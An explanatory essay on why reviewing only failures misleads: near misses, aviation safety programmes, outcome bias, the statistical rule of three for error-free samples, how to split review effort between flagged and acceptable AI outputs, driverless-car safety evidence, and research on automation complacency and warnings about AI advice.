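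The paper showed this by simulating 1,000 events, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure. The usual method found a statistically significant benefit from past failures, although nobody had learned anything. The paper then applied a better method to liver transplants, looking at the next few operations after each failure, and found little sign of learning. It did not reanalyse the launches, and Madsen and Desai allowed for additional factors that may have reduced the problem. Their conclusion is in doubt, but nobody has refuted it.

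Failure is unpleasant, and many people stop paying attention when they meet it, so they don't always learn from it. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) found that people learned more from their failures when they saw the correct answer afterwards, or when the experimenters described the stakes as money they could lose. Blame makes learning from failure harder at work. Amy Edmondson, quoted in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, asked executives how many of their organisations' failures deserved blame. They usually said between 2 and 5 per cent, but admitted that their organisations treated 70 to 90 per cent as if they did. As a result, many failures go unreported.

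Hospitals try to avoid this with morbidity and mortality conferences, where surgeons discuss deaths and complications without blaming individuals and ask what should change. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes similar meetings for AI systems used in medicine. Reviewers would follow each failure or near miss from the patient's data to the AI output, the clinician's reading of it and the effect on the patient. A case review may show whether a wrong diagnosis came from the system or from a doctor who misread a correct output, which an overall accuracy figure cannot. However, reviewers may be unable to reproduce a failure if the supplier has since updated the system.

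### Near misses look like successes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people tend to treat near misses as successes, though near misses should be especially instructive because they reveal a danger without causing the harm. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a fictional manager of a spacecraft project who had cut corners under time pressure. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and was saved only by good luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both very differently from the one whose mission failed.

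In further studies, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. This could be reasonable, because surviving a hazard is some evidence that it is less dangerous than feared. Dillon and Tinsley thought this did not fully account for the results, because people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely.

During the space shuttle Columbia's last launch, a piece of insulating foam came off and damaged its wing. The accident board found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions for which it had pictures. Because the shuttles kept landing safely, managers came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem.

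Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. For example, a homeowner whose house survives a hurricane may conclude that it is sturdy, but he may buy insurance if he learns that a falling tree missed it by a metre.

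Airlines have the same difficulty. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) covers 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines became safer after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but they learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious. In a press release on Newswise, Madsen said that 68 per cent of commercial flights involve at least one potentially hazardous error, though very few of these errors lead to an accident.

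### How aviation reviews ordinary flights and accidents

Aviation has nevertheless gone further than most industries in reviewing both kinds of result. It has four main programmes.

In flight-data monitoring, an airline downloads recordings from ordinary flights, and software picks out events such as a hard landing or an approach that was too fast. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), a trained observer sits in the cockpit on a normal flight and notes the crew's difficulties and errors, and how they handled them. Crews may refuse to be observed, and the airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observer sees.

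Confidential reporting lets pilots and others describe problems without exposing themselves to blame. NASA has run the main American system since 1976, so that pilots don't have to report mistakes directly to their regulator, and airlines have their own. Risk and Regulation's *The invisible work of risk management* explains that few flight safety investigators search wreckage. Most work for airlines and spend much of their time on reports of minor incidents and near misses. The fourth programme is the investigation of accidents, usually by an independent government body.

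| Programme | Failures it can find | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-data monitoring | Departures from set limits on any recorded flight, including those the crew did not notice | Misunderstandings that leave no trace in the measurements, and dangers for which nobody has set a limit |
| LOSA | Errors that the crew corrected or that had no effect, together with their circumstances | Rare events, and bad habits that crews drop when someone is watching |
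| Confidential reports | Problems that somebody noticed, often with an explanation | Errors that nobody noticed or wanted to report |
| Accident investigation | The detailed causes of a particular accident, from equipment to management | Dangers that have not yet caused an accident |

The programmes are most useful together. For instance, flight data might show that many crews arrive too high and too fast at one airport, but not why. Pilots might then explain in their reports that controllers there keep aircraft high to avoid other traffic. The airline would have little reason to blame the pilots, and could ask for a change to the route.

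An accident in 1974 showed the danger of keeping reports private. A TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The accident helped persuade the government to set up the national reporting system.

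Collecting information does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. ThinkReliability's *Near Misses are Crystal Balls* describes the years of near misses there before the collision. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, counted 85 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024, about two a month, when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

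### Why the simple division fails

Aviation also shows why it is a mistake to use acceptable results only as a source of confidence. In 2014 a private jet crashed at Bedford, Massachusetts, killing all seven people aboard, after its pilots tried to take off with the flight controls locked. A full check of the controls would have revealed the problem. The NTSB found from the aircraft's recorded data that the same pilots had skipped a full check before 98 per cent of their previous 175 take-offs.

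The earlier flights had all looked acceptable, but almost every one contained a hidden error. Someone who had reviewed a handful of them would probably have found the habit before anybody died. The accident alone could not have shown whether the pilots had forgotten the check once or routinely skipped it. Investigators had to look at flights on which nothing had gone wrong to find that out, which Perrow complained that investigators fail to do.

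Reviewing only poor results also gives no error rate. Suppose an AI system summarises 1,000 documents and readers complain about 30 of the summaries, all with good reason. The system made at least 30 errors, but nobody can tell from the complaints how many of the other 970 summaries are wrong. If reviewers check some of these and find that one in twenty is wrong, there are probably about 50 hidden errors, more than the 30 that readers noticed.

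Poor results can also mislead reviewers about causes. Suppose that 24 of the 30 bad summaries were of long documents. Length looks like the problem, and the company might stop using the system for anything over fifty pages. But if 800 of the 1,000 documents were long, the complaint rate was 3 per cent for both long and short ones, which nobody could discover from the complaints alone.

Some research on AI incidents has the same limitation. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures. In 77.1 per cent of them, it found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires after a system goes into use. This may well be a weakness, but the study did not look at systems without incidents, which might be monitored just as little. Missing evidence also does not prove that there was no monitoring, and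 some of the incidents date from 2020, before the Act came into force in August 2024.

The study also found evidence of compliance with the Act in 87.5 per cent of incidents that organisations detected through their own monitoring, but in only 5.3 per cent of those that outsiders detected. The study suggests that the ability to monitor is a key condition for good oversight. But an organisation that detects a failure through its own monitoring has already shown that it monitors, so much of the difference may follow from how the researchers sorted the cases.

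Few organisations seem ready to review acceptable results from medical AI. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. They describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. Hospitals that wait for visible failures may not notice a tool becoming less accurate as their patients or equipment change.

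### Judging a decision by its outcome

Someone who reviews only poor results also knows in advance that each case ended badly, and this affects how they judge the people involved. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to students, and told them how each turned out. In one case, a man with heart disease could have an operation that would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but that killed 8 per cent of patients. Students judged the doctor's decision to operate more favourably if they read that the operation had succeeded than if they read that the man had died.

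The students knew everything relevant that the doctor had known, so the outcome gave them no new information about the quality of the decision. When asked, they said outcomes should not count, but outcomes still influenced their ratings. They were also more willing to let a decision-maker decide for them after a good outcome. This willingness is a form of trust, so luck alone can raise or lower trust.

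Ellis and Davidi cite a 1984 study by Dan Zakay in which managers treated the outcome as the most important sign of a good decision. In a later study, managers saw a need for new controls and follow-up procedures only after bad outcomes. An organisation that judges decisions by their outcomes may repeat reckless decisions because they happened to work, and may punish people for sound decisions that were unlucky.

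Outside an experiment, reviewers are sometimes right to consider the outcome, because they rarely know everything the decision-maker knew, and a surgeon whose patients keep dying may well be doing something wrong. A bad outcome therefore justifies starting a review but is a poor basis for its verdict. One remedy is to give reviewers a mix of good and bad cases with the outcomes removed, and ask them to judge each decision on what was known at the time. They may then rightly approve a decision that led to a death, or find a near miss by objecting to one that ended well.

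### Could the review have found a fault?

Reviewing acceptable results gives good grounds for confidence only if the review would probably have exposed an error. A lawyer who checks the spelling in fifty contracts and finds nothing wrong has learned nothing about whether the prices are right. Similarly, checking that an AI-written report sounds plausible doesn't show that it is correct, because a wrong report may sound just as plausible. Verifying the report requires independent evidence, such as the original documents or a separate calculation.

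*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes this problem in software. A person can inspect and test an AI agent's proposed change to a program before it takes effect. But being able to inspect a change does not show that it is correct, and a change that is easy to approve can look much like one that somebody has verified. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI tool for literature reviews, similarly warns that clicking through a checkpoint creates "the appearance of oversight without its substance". After using the tool briefly, 22 of the study's 63 participants said they had high trust in its summaries without further human checking, though the study did not test whether they would skip the checks.

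An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some itself. Many airports do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of ordinary bags. Suppose two security officers each pass 500 bags in a shift and report no real weapons. If one caught nearly all the planted images and the other missed half, their supervisor has much better reason to believe the first officer's bags were safe.

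## How much confidence do checked results justify?

Planted errors measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, but reviewers usually see only a fraction of what a system produces. When they find no errors in a sample, a short calculation shows how much confidence that justifies in the rest.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system gets a share p of its results wrong, and a reviewer checks n of them at random. Each checked result has a 1 − p chance of being right, so the chance that all n are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 per cent, the reviewer would have a 37 per cent chance of finding no errors in 100 results, but only a 5 per cent chance in 300. After 300 clean checks, either the error rate is below about 1 per cent or the sample happened to contain no errors, which would be fairly unlikely at a higher rate.

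When n checks find no errors, statisticians usually set the upper limit on the error rate, p, at the value that would give that result a 5 per cent chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. An error-free sample of 300 checks therefore supports a claim that the error rate is below 1 per cent, and one of 600 supports a claim that it is below 0.5 per cent.

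*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the "rule of three" to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, the surgeon can be 95 per cent confident that its risk is no more than about 3/n. A surgeon who has done an operation 50 times without a particular disaster can therefore rule out only a risk above about 6 per cent.

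The result is an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use this limit as a cautious estimate may make worse decisions when they put it into further calculations. For example, a company might assume that a system that has passed 300 checks has an error rate of 1 per cent, and replace it with one known to be wrong 0.8 per cent of the time. Unless the company already had reason to doubt the first system, it has probably chosen the worse one. The paper recommends stating what one already knew and considering the whole range of plausible rates.

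The rule also applies only if the reviewer decides on the sample beforehand and counts everything in it. One error in 300 results raises the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. A reviewer who fixes each error and restarts the count will eventually get 300 clean results in a row, even if the system is still wrong 1 per cent of the time. On average, this takes about 1,900 checks.

Reviewers also miss errors. If they notice only a share r of them, each check has a chance of rp of exposing one, and the limit becomes 3/(rn). After 300 clean checks, the limit is 1.25 per cent if reviewers notice 80 per cent of errors and 2 per cent if they notice half. Planting errors gives an estimate of r, but a small test leaves it uncertain. Reviewers who catch all 20 planted errors might still miss one in seven, by the same reasoning as before, and real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

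### Two piles of results

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day about insurance claims. Complaints and automatic alarms flag 200 of them as poor. The other 9,800 look acceptable, but 49 of these (0.5 per cent) contain an error.

Checking all 200 flagged decisions reveals none of the 49 hidden errors, however careful the reviewers are. If they instead check 200 random decisions marked acceptable, they have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one hidden error that day (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). If they catch only 80 per cent of the errors in that sample, the chance falls to 55 per cent (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰), so they would report no hidden errors on nearly half of all days.

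A day of clean checks is weak evidence that the error rate is low. Even with perfect reviewers, 200 clean checks only support an upper limit of 1.5 per cent on the error rate, which would allow up to 147 hidden errors a day. The evidence improves if the checks continue. After five days, reviewers who catch 80 per cent of errors have a 98 per cent chance of having found at least one. Over a week, perfect reviewers would find about seven errors in 1,400 checks, which would put the error rate between 0.2 and 1 per cent.

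The flagged pile is still a much better place to look for failures. Suppose that 30 per cent of flagged decisions, or 60 a day, are real failures. If each review takes five minutes, a reviewer finds 3.6 failures an hour in the flagged pile. In the acceptable pile, even a perfect reviewer finds only one about every 17 hours. A manager who judges reviewers by the number of failures they find will therefore push them towards the flagged pile. But nobody would then know about the 49 errors hidden in the acceptable pile, which are 45 per cent of the day's 109 errors.

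### How to divide the reviewers' time

A flagged review is 60 times as likely to find a failure as a random check. If errors were unrelated, random checks would be worth doing first only if catching a hidden error saved more than 60 times as much as catching a flagged one. However, errors often share a cause, such as a rule that misreads one kind of form, so finding one hidden error may let the company prevent hundreds more.

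Suppose all 49 daily errors come from one fault, which the company fixes as soon as reviewers notice an example. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of errors need 250 random checks on average to notice one. If they make m random checks a day, this takes 250/m days, during which the system makes about 12,250/m hidden errors. This total doesn't depend on how common the error is, because a rarer fault takes longer to find but causes proportionally fewer errors each day.

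Suppose that a new fault appears every 100 days on average, and that a hidden error does k times as much harm as a flagged failure that nobody reviews. If the harm from one such unreviewed failure counts as one unit, hidden errors do an average of 122.5k/m units of harm a day. Each random check replaces a flagged review that would have found 0.3 of a failure on average, so m random checks a day add 0.3m units. The sum of the two is lowest when they are equal, which happens when m is about 20√k. For a team that can do 200 reviews a day, this gives the following split.

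| Cost of a hidden error compared with an unreviewed flagged failure | Random checks of acceptable results per day | Reviews of flagged results per day | Average number of hidden errors before reviewers find the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 | 180 | 610 |
| 4 times as much | 40 | 160 | 310 |
| 25 times as much | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| 100 times as much | 200 | 0 | 60 |

About a tenth of the checking effort should go to results that look fine, even when a hidden error does no more harm than a flagged one. The number of random checks grows with the square root of the harm, so it doubles when a hidden error becomes four times as harmful. The first row may be about right for a company sorting marketing emails. A hospital looking for tumours belongs much further down the table, because a patient with a missed tumour goes home untreated. In the last row, it makes sense to hire more reviewers,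 since people who complain still deserve an answer.

These figures depend on guesses, especially about how often new faults appear. If new faults appeared four times as often, the number of random checks should double. The model also assumes that one example is enough to diagnose a fault, and that nobody would have found it another way.

### What breaks the calculation

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, states that the rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability of error. Real reviews often do not meet these conditions.

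Many samples aren't random. A team that checks the first 200 decisions each morning learns little about the afternoon's, which may involve different customers. Reviewers may also concentrate on large claims because mistakes there cost more, but finding no errors is then evidence only about large claims. They can still check large claims more heavily if they sample large and small claims separately and calculate an upper limit on the error rate for each group.

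Errors may also cluster. Suppose the 9,800 acceptable decisions come in 98 batches of 100, and all 49 errors are in one batch. If reviewers pick 200 decisions at random from the whole day, they still have a 63 per cent chance of finding an error. If they save time by checking two whole batches, they check just as many decisions but have only a 2 per cent chance. Errors can cluster in time too, so six good days may be little evidence about a seventh on which a data feed fails.

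Reviewers who share the system's blind spots are a more serious problem, because r may be close to zero for exactly the errors the system makes. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on seven inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, two such versions would fail together on about one input in two million. The versions failed together far more often than that.

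*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses one explanation, which is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Suppose a tenth of cases are hard, and that a system and its automated checker each independently get 10 per cent of the hard cases wrong and none of the easy ones. Each is wrong 1 per cent of the time overall, but both are wrong in one case in 1,000, rather than the one in 10,000 that would follow if their errors were independent across all cases. The overlap could be larger still if the checker runs on the same AI model as the system.

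A clean record may also stop applying when the inputs change. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody could reliably predict its performance in a new setting from tests in an old one. An insurer whose system has handled car claims well for a year has little evidence about how it will handle flood claims. Volkswagen's cars, which behaved differently during tests, are an extreme case.

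Updates cause a similar difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. Strictly, the count of clean results goes back to zero after every change. At 200 checks a day, it takes three clean days to support "below 0.5 per cent" again. If the supplier updates the system every week, the count never passes 1,400 and the limit never falls below about 0.2 per cent. Engineers can reasonably rely partly on the old version's record if the change is small and they understand its effects. This is harder to justify for a retrained AI model, because retraining for one purpose may affect unrelated tasks.

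### Failures too rare to find by testing

Under the rule of three, the number of checks needed is manageable when an error rate of 1 per cent is good enough. It becomes impractically large for aircraft controls, nuclear plants and other systems where one failure could kill many people.

Butler and Finelli of NASA considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. One copy on test would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. A single failure would still give only a rough idea of the failure rate.

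The requirement is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at a rate of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft may also have many systems that need to be this reliable.

Finding and fixing faults during testing helps, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often tend to be found first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, the estimated average time between failures rose about 3.7-fold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also mention data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

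They also worked out how likely a program is to keep running after a period without failures. An observer who starts with no view about a program's reliability and sees it run for t hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for at least another t hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next 1,000 but only a 10 per cent chance of surviving the next 9,000. The observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving it an even chance of surviving a billion more.

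An observer may have other evidence before testing starts. The design may be simple, or differ only slightly from a proven one, or come from a team with a good record. Littlewood and Strigini thought such evidence was valuable but not enough to justify a claim of extreme reliability. For example, if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, their formula gives it only an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding next time. A mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of error, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Anyone who claims extreme reliability after a short test is therefore relying mostly on what they believed before the test.

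Butler and Finelli found one partial exception. If a system receives only one input a day in normal use and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the one-in-a-billion standard would take about 16 months. But a person or another program must also decide whether each answer is right. For an AI system that drafts legal advice, checking an answer could take far longer than producing it.

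### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-known test of these limits. Their makers need to show that the cars are safer than human drivers, who rarely kill anyone on a given trip. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, that a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. That distance is three divided by the death rate on American roads in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

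If the cars do sometimes kill people, the distances are much greater.

| What the developer wants to show about deaths, with 95 per cent confidence | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than that of human drivers, if nobody dies | 275 million |
| The rate to within 20 per cent, if it is about the same as for human drivers | 8.8 billion |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20 per cent lower, with an even chance of success | 5 billion |
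| The same, with an 80 per cent chance of success | 11 billion |

The 8.8 billion figure follows from a rule that applies to any kind of error. Estimating a rate to within 20 per cent requires seeing about 96 failures, however long that takes. The insurance reviewers would need 19,200 random checks, or 96 days at 200 checks a day, to estimate their hidden error rate that precisely.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that RAND and others had used the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This makes little difference to the figures in the table, because the first row does not use the bell curve and the other rows involve dozens of deaths. It matters more for much safer cars. For example, for a fleet with 80 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 177 million miles. That is too low, because even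 a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles for an 80 per cent chance of success.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has now driven distances on this scale. It reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 (in its June 2026 update) and 271.3 million by the end of June. At about 50 million miles a quarter, it would have passed 275 million in July. That would satisfy the first row of the table only if nobody had died in a crash involving one of its cars. Waymo's headline comparisons combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether anyone had. At the same pace, reaching 5 billion miles would take more than 20 more years, although the fleet may keep growing.

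Injuries are common enough to give an answer much sooner. Through June 2026, Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same cities, a difference of 841 crashes. This implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025, far too large a gap to be luck. Waymo also reported 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse.

These are the company's own comparisons, but outside researchers have reached a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. The institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The researchers counted only crashes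 that a person would probably have reported to the police, which they judged from each crash's description. The 68 per cent figure is based on 64 crashes, so chance alone could have moved it by about eight percentage points either way. Results also varied widely between cities, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the roads they use. Quartz (2026) notes that they drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, so the results provide little evidence about country roads. The national death rate is also an imperfect benchmark for city taxis because it includes country roads and motorcycles. Waymo has changed its software over the years, so the miles come from a series of systems.

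Kalra and Paddock argued that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They therefore recommended simulations and pilot schemes, along with rules that regulators could revise as evidence arrived. Nothing since has contradicted their argument. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and most of the evidence about its safety came afterwards, from paying passengers' journeys.

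The evidence for other companies is much weaker. American regulators require them to report crashes but not the number of miles their cars drive, and IIHS found that only Waymo published its driverless mileage. IIHS researchers counted the crashes that a person would probably have reported, 50 involving Cruise's cars and 10 involving Zoox's, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company without the mileage.

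## Do people keep checking an automated system that usually works?

People, including experts, tend to check a machine less as they come to trust it. Calculations based on checks that found no errors assume instead that reviewers stay equally careful, however long a system goes without an error. Warnings to be sceptical have done little to prevent the decline in checking. People do better if they have seen the machine fail, or if they have a check that can expose its mistakes.

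### How trust in a machine rises and falls

Much of the early evidence comes from experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. The psychologist Neville Moray and his colleagues had people run the plant by hand or with automatic controllers, and sometimes made the equipment faulty. In 1992 John Lee and Moray reported that trust fell when a fault appeared and recovered only gradually. In 1996 Bonnie Muir and Moray reported that any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one that did not affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function could spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent equipment.

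Trust also affected what people did. Muir and Moray's participants used the automatic systems they trusted and not the others, as *The Importance of Distrust in AI* notes. Lee and Moray found that operators did not use automation if they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Operators who have little trust in an automatic controller may therefore still use it if they trust their own skill even less.

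Muir and Moray also found that people monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. These participants seem to have watched the machine mainly when they doubted it, unlike the carrier crews, who kept watching even though they relied heavily on one another.

In 2004 Lee and Katrina See drew on this research to argue that designers should aim for calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do, rather than as much trust as possible. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. People who trust a system too much follow it even when it is wrong, while those who trust it too little ignore correct advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) says false alarms often cause the second problem.

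To decide what to check, users need to know where a system fails as well as how often. Suppose a translation program gets nearly all everyday emails right but makes serious mistakes in a third of contracts. A user who has the same fairly high trust in both, based on the program's average reliability, will check too many emails and too few contracts.

Lee and See also described how mistaken distrust can sustain itself. Someone who distrusts a system avoids it, and so never finds out that it works well. Excessive trust can last for a similar reason, because someone who never checks a system does not find its hidden errors, and every result looks like a success.

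### Why checking declines

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on automation complacency in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that it occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. They missed more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it kept changing. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they missed very few.

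Checking also becomes less rewarding as a system improves. Suppose each check takes two minutes. If the system is wrong one time in ten, a checker who misses nothing finds an error every 20 minutes on average. If it is wrong one time in a thousand, she finds one every 33 hours of checking, about a working week. Her other tasks produce visible results much sooner, and nobody is likely to complain if she spends more time on them.

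Some of this decline is sensible, because a reliable system needs less checking. But people can easily cut back too far. They rarely know the true error rate, and those who have stopped checking will not notice if it rises.

Parasuraman and Manzey also reviewed research on automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output too much weight. The bias leads to errors of omission, such as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour because the software did not mark it, and errors of commission, such as when she orders a biopsy because the software marked a harmless shadow.

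Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. An expert may be better at recognising an error once she looks for it, but other work competes for her attention, and long experience of a reliable system gives her more reasons not to look. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the least experienced were the most likely to follow them. In a 1998 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

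Other evidence is more favourable to experts. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers through Amazon, who earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias had experts do tasks like those in their own jobs. The few studies of such experts that did find bias found much less of it.

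The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies arose because participants had no reason to review the advice properly. It covers too few studies to settle the question, but it gives good reason not to apply results from paid volunteers directly to a hospital. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

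### Letting trainees see the system fail

One remedy is to show people failures they would otherwise rarely see. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm. The others only heard that such failures might occur.

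The people who had experienced missed alarms were less complacent about the alarms afterwards and made fewer errors of omission. But they were no less complacent about the aid's diagnoses, and no less likely to act on a wrong one. They had evidently learned that the aid could miss a fault, but not that it might misidentify one.

In another experiment from the same laboratory, trainees experienced rare failures in an aid that diagnosed faults. They then checked its recommendations more thoroughly than other trainees did, but were still at risk of following a wrong one. The two experiments suggest that trainees should see each kind of failure that matters. A hospital that shows its radiologists only the tumours an aid has missed may do little to protect them from the aid's false alarms.

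Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (*Misuse of automation*) varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether this was its first or second failure. They found that failures affected people's trust more than good performance did. Showing people a few failures in training may therefore offset a lot of uneventful use. However, training can't cover kinds of failure that nobody has anticipated, and its effect may wear off during years of reliable service. Errors planted in everyday work, like the false weapons in airport X-rays, could remind people that the system can fail.

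### Telling people to be sceptical

In 2025, psychologists at Paderborn University in Germany tested whether a warning, which is cheaper than training, would help people using an AI that sometimes gave bad advice. They ran four experiments with 61 students in the laboratory and 70 people online. In both settings, some participants sorted coloured shapes into two types, using rules they had to work out from examples, and others judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real photographs or AI-generated.

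Participants first classified 216 images alone, then in a later session classified images with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had generated the advice themselves, so they knew when it was wrong. Each piece of advice had a 90 per cent chance of being right in the first third of the session. This fell to 75, 60 and finally 45 per cent in the middle third, then returned to 90 per cent. The three best performers in each study won a bonus.

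Before the second session, all participants learned that the AI was very good but could make mistakes. Half also read that some mistakes might be obvious to a human, and that intuition was a useful guide to the rest. This group was told to use the AI's advice cautiously and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

The researchers scored people on how well they told the two categories apart, on a scale where zero means guessing. The table shows the average change in score from the session without advice to the session with it.

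| | Neutral instructions | Instructions to stay sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | +0.89 | +0.85 |
| When the advice was right | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| When the advice was wrong | −0.68 | −0.64 |

The sceptical group benefited slightly less from the advice overall, though this difference could be due to chance. The evidence that they gained less from correct advice was stronger. They may also have lost less from wrong advice, but this difference was even smaller and quite uncertain. The warning appeared to help in only one of the four experiments. It is therefore safer to conclude that the warning didn't help than that it did much harm.

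Participants noticed when the advice got worse, and by the end of the bad period they reported less trust and more distrust than before. The published abstract gives the opposite result, but the detailed results and the discussion both report lower trust and higher distrust. Trust and distrust moved in opposite directions, as they would if they were opposite ends of a single scale, although this does not rule out the two factors that researchers found in the trust questionnaire. Surprisingly, distrust rose more among people given neutral instructions than among those told to be sceptical.

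Participants didn't get better at using the advice with experience. Their scores in the last third of the session were about the same as in the first. People who reported more distrust tended to lose less from wrong advice, but they also gained less from right advice. Their distrust seems to have reduced the influence of all the advice without helping them pick out the bad advice.

A warning to doubt an AI can make its user's results worse if she can't tell which answers are wrong. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right, while its user would get 70 per cent right alone. If she always follows the AI, she gets 90 right. Now suppose a warning leads her to overrule it in 20 cases, without knowing which of its answers are wrong. The AI would have got about 18 of those cases right, but she gets 14, so her total falls to 86. If she instead has a test that exposes eight of the ten wrong answers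 and shows her how to correct them, her total rises to 98.

The same department followed this up in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (2026), which measured people's attention while they looked at correctly and incorrectly labelled shapes. Wrong labels reduced people's overall capacity to process what they saw, but the researchers found no sign that this helped them judge the labels. Wrongly labelled shapes drew no more attention than correctly labelled ones, but shapes that were harder to classify did draw more.

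Many chatbots always display a warning that they can make mistakes, similar to the Paderborn instructions. Evidence on such disclaimers is mixed. In 2024, Metzger and colleagues found that a disclaimer shown before a conversation did not change people's attitudes to a chatbot's answers. The same year, Bo and colleagues found that a disclaimer reduced over-reliance when it stayed visible throughout. A constant reminder may work better than a single warning, though it doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

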